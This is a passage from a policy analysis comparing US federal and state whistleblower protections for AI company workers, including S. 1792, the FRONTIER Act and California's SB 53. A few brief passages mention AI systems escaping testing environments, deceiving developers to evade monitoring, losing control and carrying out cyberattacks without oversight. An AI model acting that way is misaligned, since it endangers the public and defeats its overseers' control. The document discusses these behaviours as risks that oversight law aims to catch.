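No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive or alter a worker's rights and remedies under the bill. This would bar any agreement that requires arbitration, mediation or another private process before she could seek relief. The ban is broader than Sarbanes-Oxley's rule against pre-dispute arbitration agreements, which does not cover mediation or other private procedures. An employee could therefore take her case to the Labor Department or a jury regardless of what she signed when she was hired.

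The bill's effect on secrecy agreements is more limited. A company could not use an NDA to take away protection for a report to Congress. But the bill has no equivalent of the SEC's Rule 21F-17, and it does not forbid or penalize writing such an agreement or asking staff to sign it. An employee would have to know that the clause against reporting was unenforceable, report anyway and wait for her employer to punish her before she had a remedy. Employees without good legal advice might assume the clause was binding.

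Non-disparagement agreements would mostly survive. The bill does not treat public criticism as a protected disclosure, so a company could still pay departing staff to refrain from it. This fits Grassley's assurance that he does not want to overturn confidentiality agreements in general, but it means the terms that made OpenAI notorious in 2024 would remain largely legal. The bill also has no provision displacing state law, so workers in California and New York would keep the protections they already have.

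### The June 2026 defence bill amendment

On 24 June 2026 Grassley and Coons submitted SA 6115, the amendment linked to their whistleblower proposal, to S. 4784, the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Congress often attaches unrelated measures to this annual defence policy bill. The Congressional Record (2026) lists SA 6115 and another amendment the two senators submitted that day, SA 6444, but gives no subject for either. The listing therefore does not show whether they kept the wording of S. 1792 or revised it to fix problems such as the 90-day deadline or the missing burden of proof in court.

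The two proposals differ in form. S. 1792 began with six sponsors, while SA 6115 has two. S. 1792 is also a separate bill, which the Senate sent to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. SA 6115 is an amendment that would become part of a much larger defence bill and would not need that committee's approval. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which leaves it available for senators to call up later and does not mean that they rejected it.

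## The case for protection inside a national AI framework

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want Congress to protect whistleblowers through a national law on frontier AI that also covers transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, and sought comments before introducing a bill. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam joined them. Obernolte has also supported a stand-alone whistleblower law, having introduced H.R. 3460, the House companion to S. 1792.

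In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a joint op-ed in Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan credit California, New York and Illinois with serious work on frontier AI, including whistleblower protections, but argue that the risks cross state lines. *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes the plan as turning the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and retaliation into national standards.

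There is a good practical argument for putting these subjects in one law. AI developers have few federal rules to break, so their staff have few violations to report. The draft would create many more rules. A large developer would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. If the company skipped a test that its plan required, it would break federal law, and an engineer could report this without showing how dangerous the model was. Whistleblower protection in the nuclear industry already works much the same way.

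Audits also depend on what employees are willing to say. An auditor can read a company's test results but may have to ask employees whether the tests were thorough or whether a manager overruled the employees who ran them. Employees who fear dismissal will probably answer cautiously. S. 1792 does not list private auditors among those a worker may report to, so passing it separately might not help. Congress could solve this easily by writing the audit and whistleblower rules together.

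### The draft's ban on retaliation

Section 113 of the draft would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors for lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that the section would protect reports of any violation of federal law or regulations related to the development, deployment or operation of AI. Workers at any employer would qualify, although most of the draft's other safety duties would apply only to frontier developers.

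A worker could report to a regulatory official, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or Congress. Fisher Phillips does not mention auditors, so the draft may not protect staff who speak frankly to them. The remedies closely match those in S. 1792, and no contract or arbitration agreement could waive them.

The draft differs from S. 1792 mainly in what a worker may report. Both accounts of the draft describe protection for reports of violations, and neither mentions S. 1792's wording on "substantial and specific danger". The draft would partly make up for this by imposing more rules on companies, so workers could report more kinds of violation. But if a researcher discovered a danger that her company's safety plan did not anticipate, and the company was following the plan, she would have no violation to report.

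The draft also falls short of the state laws it is meant to turn into a national standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, which both require frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights and to give them a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The draft requires neither. SB 53 also protects some warnings of catastrophic danger even when the company has broken no law. The draft would add nothing for a California engineer with such a warning, and she could end up worse off if it displaced her state's protections.

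### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

Obernolte and Trahan proposed a bargain in which large developers would accept new federal duties in exchange for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would face the heaviest duties. They would have to publish and follow a safety plan, and hire a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body that would check whether they followed the plan and whether it was adequate. Frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious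 injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center, compared with its current $15 million.

In return, developers would no longer have to follow state frontier laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315. The draft would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. States could still regulate how people use AI after its release. The draft would also preserve product liability claims and general laws on civil rights, consumer privacy and the workplace.

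The draft's effect on state whistleblower rules written for AI companies is less clear. A developer could argue that the draft displaces the rules in SB 53 because they are part of a law on model development. An employee could answer that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not how a company trains a model. The exception for general workplace laws would not settle the matter, because the SB 53 rules apply only to frontier developers. Adding a sentence that expressly preserves state whistleblower protections would settle it.

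Preemption would end after three years unless Congress extended it, and states could then enforce their own laws again. The federal duties would continue. Trahan's office argues that the deadline would force Congress to revisit the subject and consider new court decisions and changes in the technology.

### Earlier attempts to stop state AI laws

Congress had already rejected a much broader version of preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The moratorium came with almost no requirements for developers. Senators discussed cutting it to five years, but in July 2025 they voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

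Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, the NDAA, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. Later that month President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking his advisers to propose legislation for a national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress or a series of court victories.

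Obernolte and Trahan offered much more in exchange for preemption and limited its scope and duration, so the 99–1 vote is weak evidence of how the Senate would treat their proposal. It does suggest that many senators, including Republicans, are unwilling to override state laws without replacing them with something substantial.

### Objections to the draft

Labour advocates and civil society groups quickly opposed the draft, and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected it within hours, Fisher Phillips reports. The commission thought the draft was inadequate for the scale of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan had already faced considerable criticism for considering preemption, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes. Some industry groups also objected, according to Washington Examiner's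 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been sceptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies.

Critics mainly argue that preemption would freeze state efforts to hold AI companies accountable at a critical moment. The sponsors reply that companies cannot reasonably follow fifty sets of rules, and Houchin adds that a patchwork would help China. At least for frontier safety, the patchwork is so far more a prediction than a present burden. The laws in California, New York and Illinois have much in common, and the draft closely follows them. But there are real differences between the state laws. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

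The distinction between developing AI and using it matters a great deal to unions. Fisher Phillips concludes that preemption would not affect state and city laws on how employers use AI, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination or New York City's audit requirement for automated hiring tools. The draft would also require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. These provisions address the fear that the draft would override workplace rules on AI, but they do not give whistleblowers at AI companies the stronger protections available in some states.

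It is harder to tell which consumer protection laws would survive. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a state law that regulates how a company offers a chatbot to the public probably would. But if the law requires the company to change how it trains or tests the underlying model, a court might treat it as regulating development. Many state laws do some of both, so consumer groups have good reason to worry about litigation even over laws that the sponsors intend to preserve.

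People who work on AI safety have more specific objections to the whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded AIWI, call the draft a substantial step forward "to an extent". They object that it shares S. 1792's gaps on silencing agreements and unpaid outside researchers, and that neither text makes clear whether cancelling a worker's equity counts as retaliation. Putting whistleblower protection in a larger law neither fixes these problems nor makes them harder to fix.

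The sponsors' best answer to the critics is that states would share in enforcement. State attorneys general could receive the confidential incident and audit reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. A state could therefore act even if the federal government chose not to. But it could enforce only the standard Congress had set and could not write a stricter one in response to a new danger.

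### The FRONTIER Act leaves out whistleblowers

On 23 July 2026 the same six representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which turns the draft's central safety provisions into a bill. Houchin cited news from that week of an AI system breaking out of its developer's testing environment, and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

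The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no whistleblower protections. None of its nine sections forbids retaliation, limits nondisclosure agreements or gives a dismissed employee a remedy.

| Subject | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation against workers | Ban, with reinstatement, double back pay and damages | No provision |
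| Deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifier for every large developer | Annual independent audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for very large ones |
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate model development | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
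| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

The press release does not mention whistleblowers, and neither it nor the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains why the bill omits the draft's section 113. Committee jurisdiction is a plausible reason. The House sent H.R. 3460 to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the FRONTIER Act to two other committees. A ban on retaliation might have added a third committee to a bill that was already hard to pass.

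An employee could still report critical safety incidents through the bill's confidential system, because it would be open to any "member of the public". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numerical values that determine how it works), loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports and limit access to officials who needed to see them.

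The system would be a poor substitute for whistleblower protection. Confidentiality protects an employee only if her employer cannot guess who made the report, and the employer may guess easily when only five people knew about the incident. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers but could ignore those from the public. The public could report only incidents that had already happened. The bill creates a separate channel for reporting catastrophic risks before they cause harm, but only large developers could use it. An engineer who expected a model to escape next month could not report it through either channel, and nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing her for warning about it.

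Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The first reliable evidence of such a risk might well come from an employee. Auditors would have a right of access to a company's personnel, but those personnel would have no federal protection for answering honestly. The bill therefore weakens the sponsors' case for a single framework, because it keeps the audits but leaves out the protection that would make them more reliable.

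Some employees could rely on state law instead. The bill preserves general state laws that do not target AI developers, and California's section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of federal statutes. A San Francisco engineer who told a regulator that her company had failed to report the theft of a model would probably be protected, subject to the law's exception for trade secrets. An engineer in a state without a similar law might have no protection.

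H.R. 3460 would fill much of the gap if Congress passed it too. It would protect reports of any violation of federal law in the development of AI, so it would automatically cover breaches of every duty in the FRONTIER Act. The new Under Secretary would write regulations and would clearly count as a regulatory official, which would settle some of the doubt about where a worker should take a warning. Congress could therefore get most of the benefits the sponsors describe by passing the two bills separately.

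### State whistleblower rules under the new preemption clause

The FRONTIER Act would probably leave state bans on retaliation in place, including those written for AI companies. Its preemption clause covers information that a developer discloses, outside assessments of a developer, and incidents that a developer reports to a government. An employee who writes to a state official does none of these things on the developer's behalf. But the bill does not expressly preserve whistleblower laws, so a company could still argue that it preempts them.

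Preemption could also weaken these protections indirectly. If a state protects employees who report violations of its transparency rules, and federal law stops the state from enforcing those rules, a company might argue that there is no longer any violation to report. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The timing makes this problem worse. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish and begin following their federal safety plans, but the bill sets no delay for preemption. Until then, states might be unable to enforce their own safety-plan requirements even though the federal requirement had not yet begun. An employee who found her company ignoring its plan during that time might struggle to identify any law it had broken. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption of each state duty until the matching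 federal duty took effect.

The clause is also ambiguous because it bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers without defining "new". The sponsors evidently intend it to cover existing laws, since they name three of them. But a state could argue that obligations it adopted before the federal law are not new, so it can still enforce them.

### The bill's progress since July

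The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Fisher Phillips had predicted in June that the draft was unlikely to advance before the August recess. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect it to get out of committee, because parts of the industry and members of Congress opposed it.

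The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills, which lets Congress pass the less controversial parts without settling the argument over preemption. But whistleblower protection could also fail while the audits and the preemption of state laws pass. Supporters hoped for a committee hearing on the package, where members could ask why the FRONTIER Act omitted the ban on retaliation.

One possible compromise would be to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal standard, so that states could keep stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act as introduced makes no exception for stricter state laws. The compromise would answer the main objection from the draft's critics, but it would give up much of the uniformity that the sponsors promised developers in July.

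Courts may also find it hard to decide which state laws are weaker. A state might require faster incident reports but less thorough audits than the federal law does, and a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time. Comparing each duty separately would let the state keep its faster deadline, but developers would have to follow a mix of state and federal rules.

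## The case for state protections

Supporters of state protections want states to pass whistleblower laws for AI companies without waiting for Congress, and to keep them if Congress acts later. California's SB 53 has forbidden some kinds of retaliation at frontier developers since January 2026. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York relies on its general employment law, which in some ways protects AI workers better than SB 53 does.

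### Reasons for states to act first

States have moved much faster than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Congress has had S. 1792 since May 2025 but has not passed it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. Anthropic would prefer a federal law but supported SB 53 because AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (letter in California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025, an analysis written for the Assembly's vote).

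California can also protect many of the most likely whistleblowers on its own because of where they work. Its Labor Code protects people whose employment contracts come under California law, which includes much of the staff at the leading AI laboratories.

Supporters also value states as places to test policy. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which companies the law covers. Other states can learn from the result and improve on it. But Illinois has so far copied most of California's whistleblower wording, so Congress may learn less from comparing those two states than from comparing either with New York.

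### Covered employees

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In January 2026, Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, identified only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI qualified as large. The number has probably grown since, because newer models tend to need more computing power. But companies often keep secret how much they use, so an employee may not know whether her employer meets the threshold.

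The protection for warnings about lawful dangers is narrower still. It applies only to a "covered employee", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The bill's list of incidents is similar to the FRONTIER Act's, and theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it causes harm.

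It is unclear how many people that definition includes. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a court that read it broadly could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft of the model weights. A court that read it narrowly might include only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming would have to guess whether a court would include them.

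SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although AI companies often use both to test models for dangerous abilities. It also does not mention former employees. S. 1792 would cover former employees and contractors. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nonetheless calls SB 53 a step forward because it protects internal reports and requires companies to tell workers about their rights.

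### The threshold for catastrophic risk

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, but the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

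- by giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very serious dangers. A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help generally does not count, however much damage it does. If a model threatened hundreds of lives at different times and through different channels, the deaths might not come from a "single incident". A fall in a company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

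An OpenAI safety employee who foresaw the Hugging Face incident could have described a cyberattack without human oversight, by a model outside its developer's control. To qualify for protection, she would also have needed reasonable cause to expect mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company might not meet that condition. Her case would have been stronger if she had warned that the same weakness could let a model attack a hospital network or a power grid.

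Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy has said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a problem would cause this much damage. She is right that the damage is hard to estimate, but the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe", not proof. However, the law does not say how probable a "material" risk must be, so a cautious employee may well stay silent.

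Rosenberg's remark comes from a December 2025 San Francisco Public Press investigation, *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The investigation also reports that SB 53 mostly protects workers only after harm has occurred, but under the statute a covered employee may warn of a catastrophic risk before anyone has been hurt. Several of the critical safety incidents listed in the law do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees the law covers and what companies must report to the state.

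### New rules for employees to report

SB 53 may protect more workers through the duties it places on companies than through its whistleblower provisions on catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee who reports a breach of these duties to a government agency can rely on section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, even if she is not a "covered employee" under SB 53.

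A product manager who learned that her company had skipped a test promised in its framework could therefore report the breach without having to estimate how many people it could harm. The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft. If SB 53 had been in force in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security at OpenAI might have counted as a report of a violation, provided the company's security fell short of its published framework.

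The protection is only as useful as the promises companies make. SB 53 does not tell developers which tests to run or how good their security must be. If a company publishes a vague framework, its employees have fewer breaches to report, so the company has a reason to promise less.

Covered employees have a further advantage because SB 53's own ban on retaliation does not repeat section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets. A covered safety researcher who gave alarming test results to the Attorney General would therefore have a stronger argument than a colleague who did the same but was not covered and had to rely on section 1102.5.

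### Contracts, notices and anonymous reports

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A company therefore breaks the law by writing such a clause, even if it never enforces it. S. 1792 would only keep such a clause from limiting a worker's rights. California also bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports protected by section 1102.5.

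The ban protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not give her a right to speak publicly or to journalists. A company could probably still ask departing staff to promise not to disparage it, as OpenAI did, as long as the agreement allowed protected reports. The law does not mention vested equity, so a worker whose company cancelled her shares over a report would have to persuade a court that this was retaliation.

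Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work and sending an equivalent one to new and remote staff, or by giving each of them written notice every year and ensuring they acknowledge it. Large frontier developers must also provide an internal process for anonymous reports and send whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report, so the board should hear about serious warnings even if managers would rather it did not.

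SB 53's internal reporting process may not keep whistleblowers anonymous. The Institute for Law & AI points out that nothing expressly stops a company from trying to identify an internal whistleblower, and that this is easier if only a small group may use the process. An employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. If her belief was sincere but unreasonable and the company identified her, SB 53 might not protect her.

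### Lawsuits under SB 53

SB 53 lets a covered employee sue if she suffers retaliation, and the court may order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees if she wins. The law also expressly applies the worker-friendly "contributing factor" test to these lawsuits, which S. 1792 does not clearly do.

An engineer who sues over retaliation can ask for a temporary injunction, a court order that could keep her in her job while the case continues and spare her months without pay. She only needs to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order.

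The penalties are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks the rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, but not for retaliation. A lawsuit and the publicity around it probably deter these companies more than the fines do.

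### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. California's *SB 1047* would have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a developer was violating certain requirements or that its model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would also have barred a developer's contractors and subcontractors from silencing or punishing their own employees. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the bill would have covered contractors, advisers and board members as well.

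After the veto, Newsom asked a group of AI experts to advise on a new law. Their June 2025 report recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. An earlier version of SB 53 partly followed that advice, and the California Legislature described it as protecting "employees and contractors of large developers". Amendments on 5 September 2025 removed contractors and protected only staff in safety roles when they report dangers that break no law. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

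Wiener later said he could not remember the details of these changes, and his office would not name the groups involved. Explaining the narrower protections to the Public Press, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, said that if too many people could use them, more would do so unfairly, and that companies had legitimate worries about their trade secrets. The argument is somewhat persuasive for contractors who move between rival laboratories, but less so for a company's own engineers, because a report to the Attorney General does not make a secret public, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law.

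Wiener defends the final law, SB 53, as a "light touch" that shows safety need not hold back innovation. New York and several federal laws already protected reports of lawful but unsafe practices, though he has called SB 53's protection for them the first he was aware of. His stronger claim is that SB 53 extended this protection to California's AI industry, where section 1102.5 had covered only reports of violations.

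Anthropic supported the bill, including what it called "clear whistleblower protections", and Wiener's office said the company gave technical assistance. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. They argued that California's whistleblower law was already robust and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They also said that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective because researchers often disagree about what is risky.

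The standard does leave room for disagreement, as the trade groups argued, but New York applies a very similar one to employers in every industry. The groups also mistakenly cited Sarbanes-Oxley as a law that protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health. Its whistleblower section deals with fraud and securities violations. The rules they preferred, which are tied to illegal conduct, would not cover the dangerous but legal activity that SB 53 was meant to address.

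### New York's RAISE Act

New York considered whistleblower protections for the RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI, but left them out. Section 1422 of a May 2025 version of the bill would have barred large developers from retaliating against employees who warned their employer or the attorney general of a "substantial risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as death or injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer could have faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each employee it retaliated against, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025).

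Section 1422 now deals with incident reporting, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists no section on employee protection. The Public Press explains that New York will rely on existing law, which means section 740. That section protects employees who warn of dangers even when they are lawful, and it sets no minimum number of casualties.

This was probably a good trade for workers. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, but a researcher in Manhattan can report a wider range of dangers that break no law than a covered employee in San Francisco can. When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, she will also be able to report breaches of it under section 740. She will not have California's right to an anonymous internal process with monthly updates.

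### Illinois SB 315

Illinois combined an AI law modelled on California's SB 53 with a strong general one. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that the AI law, SB 315, passed with broad bipartisan support and that OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it. The whistleblower section of SB 315 repeats most of SB 53, including the definition of a covered employee, the limits on contracts, and the monthly and quarterly updates on internal reports. SB 53 already requires those updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine treats them as an improvement on California's law.

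Illinois's *Public Act 0538*, as enacted, adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. But its whistleblower section leaves out California's rules on burden of proof, attorney's fees and injunctions. The act also creates no private right to sue over violations, so an employee who faced retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

The Whistleblower Act protects any employee who tells a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about what she believes in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have covered more people, because it defined employees to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm.

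| Law | Who may warn of a lawful danger | Minimum harm | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees in safety roles at frontier developers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Reasonable cause |
| New York section 740 | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | No fixed number | Reasonable belief |
| Illinois SB 315 | Employees in safety roles at frontier developers | Same as California | Reasonable cause |
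| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees of any employer | No fixed number | Good faith |

SB 315 also added a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. The act's main reporting provisions specify who may receive a report, but this sentence does not. An employee could argue that it protects her even if she tells a newspaper. Her employer would answer that the legislature did not mean to make such a large change in so few words, and that the sentence protects only reports of actual violations. No court has ruled on the question because the provision is not yet in force.

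### Use of SB 53 so far

The first official figures on reports under SB 53 are due in 2027. From 1 January that year, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary, anonymised and aggregated, of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. Until then, outsiders have little information, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and companies have to share internal ones only with their officers and directors.

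Even the official figures will be incomplete, because they will leave out warnings that employees gave only to a supervisor, a federal authority or the company's anonymous process. A low number could mean that companies fixed problems early, or that employees did not trust the law enough to use it.

### Limits on what a state can do

State law protects workers unevenly. An engineer in San Francisco may have a claim under SB 53 while a colleague doing the same job for the same company in Seattle or London does not. Because large AI companies have staff in many places, the person who finds a danger may work outside the states that protect whistleblowers. Companies could also move safety teams out of those states, though that would be an expensive way to avoid a fairly modest law.

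A state also has little control over what federal officials do with a warning. SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority", but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that this includes members of Congress and finds no federal body with established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A covered employee who wrote to Senator Grassley's office about a danger that broke no law might therefore have no protection under SB 53. S. 1792 would expressly cover reports to Congress.

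She would be safer writing to California's Attorney General, but that office has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. It could pass her report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government and hope that one of them acts.

An employee worried about the armed forces' lawful use of a model would also have much less protection under California law than one worried about a commercial release. SB 53 does not count a risk from lawful federal activity as catastrophic, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. Federal law can also preempt SB 53, so California cannot guarantee that its protections will last.

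## The case for caution about a new federal law

Critics of new whistleblower legislation argue that current law and company policies already let AI workers raise concerns, or that a bill like S. 1792 would cause new problems for employers. Most have made these arguments about California's SB 53 or AI regulation in general, and very few have addressed S. 1792.

### Opposition to S. 1792 itself

No AI company, trade association or member of Congress seems to have published a case against S. 1792. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it names no objector. The silence is weak evidence that companies accept the bill, because they can lobby in private and have little reason to criticise whistleblower protection publicly while the bill is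 not moving.

Supporters of the bill accuse the industry of obstruction. In a December 2025 coalition letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups wrote that the industry actors who want preemption have "consistently opposed federal legislation". This claim is about federal AI laws in general and does not show that any company opposed S. 1792.

The closest thing to criticism of S. 1792 itself comes from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. In June 2025 it warned that companies could face complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, safeguards that a worker considers insufficient and "other subjective concerns". The firm suggested that industry groups might want to comment on the bill's scope, but it was advising clients about legal risk and did not ask Congress to reject the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made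 a fuller case against SB 53 in 2025. Much of their argument would also apply to S. 1792, because the two texts use nearly the same danger standard.

### Existing law and company policies

The trade groups considered California's general whistleblower law sufficient and saw no need to give one industry a special rule. An opponent of S. 1792 could now make this argument more strongly, because California and Illinois have since adopted protections for AI workers and OpenAI has changed its exit agreements. Many of the people most likely to discover a catastrophic risk work in California, so a federal law might mostly duplicate rights they already have.

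That argument works best for a safety researcher in San Francisco who wants to warn the state's Attorney General. It is much weaker for her colleague who trains models, who may not be a "covered employee" under SB 53, and for anyone in a state without a similar law. The National Law Review argues that AI workers lack "explicit" safeguards. Explicit safeguards have some practical value, because an engineer who has to pay a lawyer to find out whether one of several statutes covers her may decide to say nothing. Sayidali and colleagues also reject the complaint about industry-specific rules, because they think whistleblower laws succeed when lawmakers tailor them to an industry.

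Critics can also point to the companies' own policies. In its Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who report concerns in good faith. It also runs an anonymous hotline. Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind's staff, bans retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law. Anthropic has published a whistleblowing policy too. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, the company promised staff in October 2024 that they could report breaches of that policy anonymously. It also said it would not use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

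That last promise goes further than S. 1792, which would not affect most non-disparagement agreements. Company policies have other advantages over a statute. Employees can use a hotline to report worries too vague for any court to recognise as a substantial and specific danger, and the report can reach someone able to fix the problem that week. A company can also improve its policy without waiting for Congress.

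But a company can weaken its policy just as easily. It also investigates complaints against itself, and a worker who thinks it has broken a promise may have no good way to enforce that promise. She could sue for breach of contract, but employers often state that their policies are not contracts. A company can also have both a good reporting channel and a bad contract, as OpenAI did in 2024 with its hotline and exit agreements, and an employee deciding whether to speak will probably pay more attention to the contract.

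The bill's supporters make a similar point about fear. The letter from 22 organisations, which Senator Grassley's office published, relies on what the Right to Warn signatories said about themselves. Nobody has measured how many employees kept quiet out of fear. Still, a published policy can reduce that fear only if employees trust the company to follow it when a complaint is embarrassing.

### The White House accord

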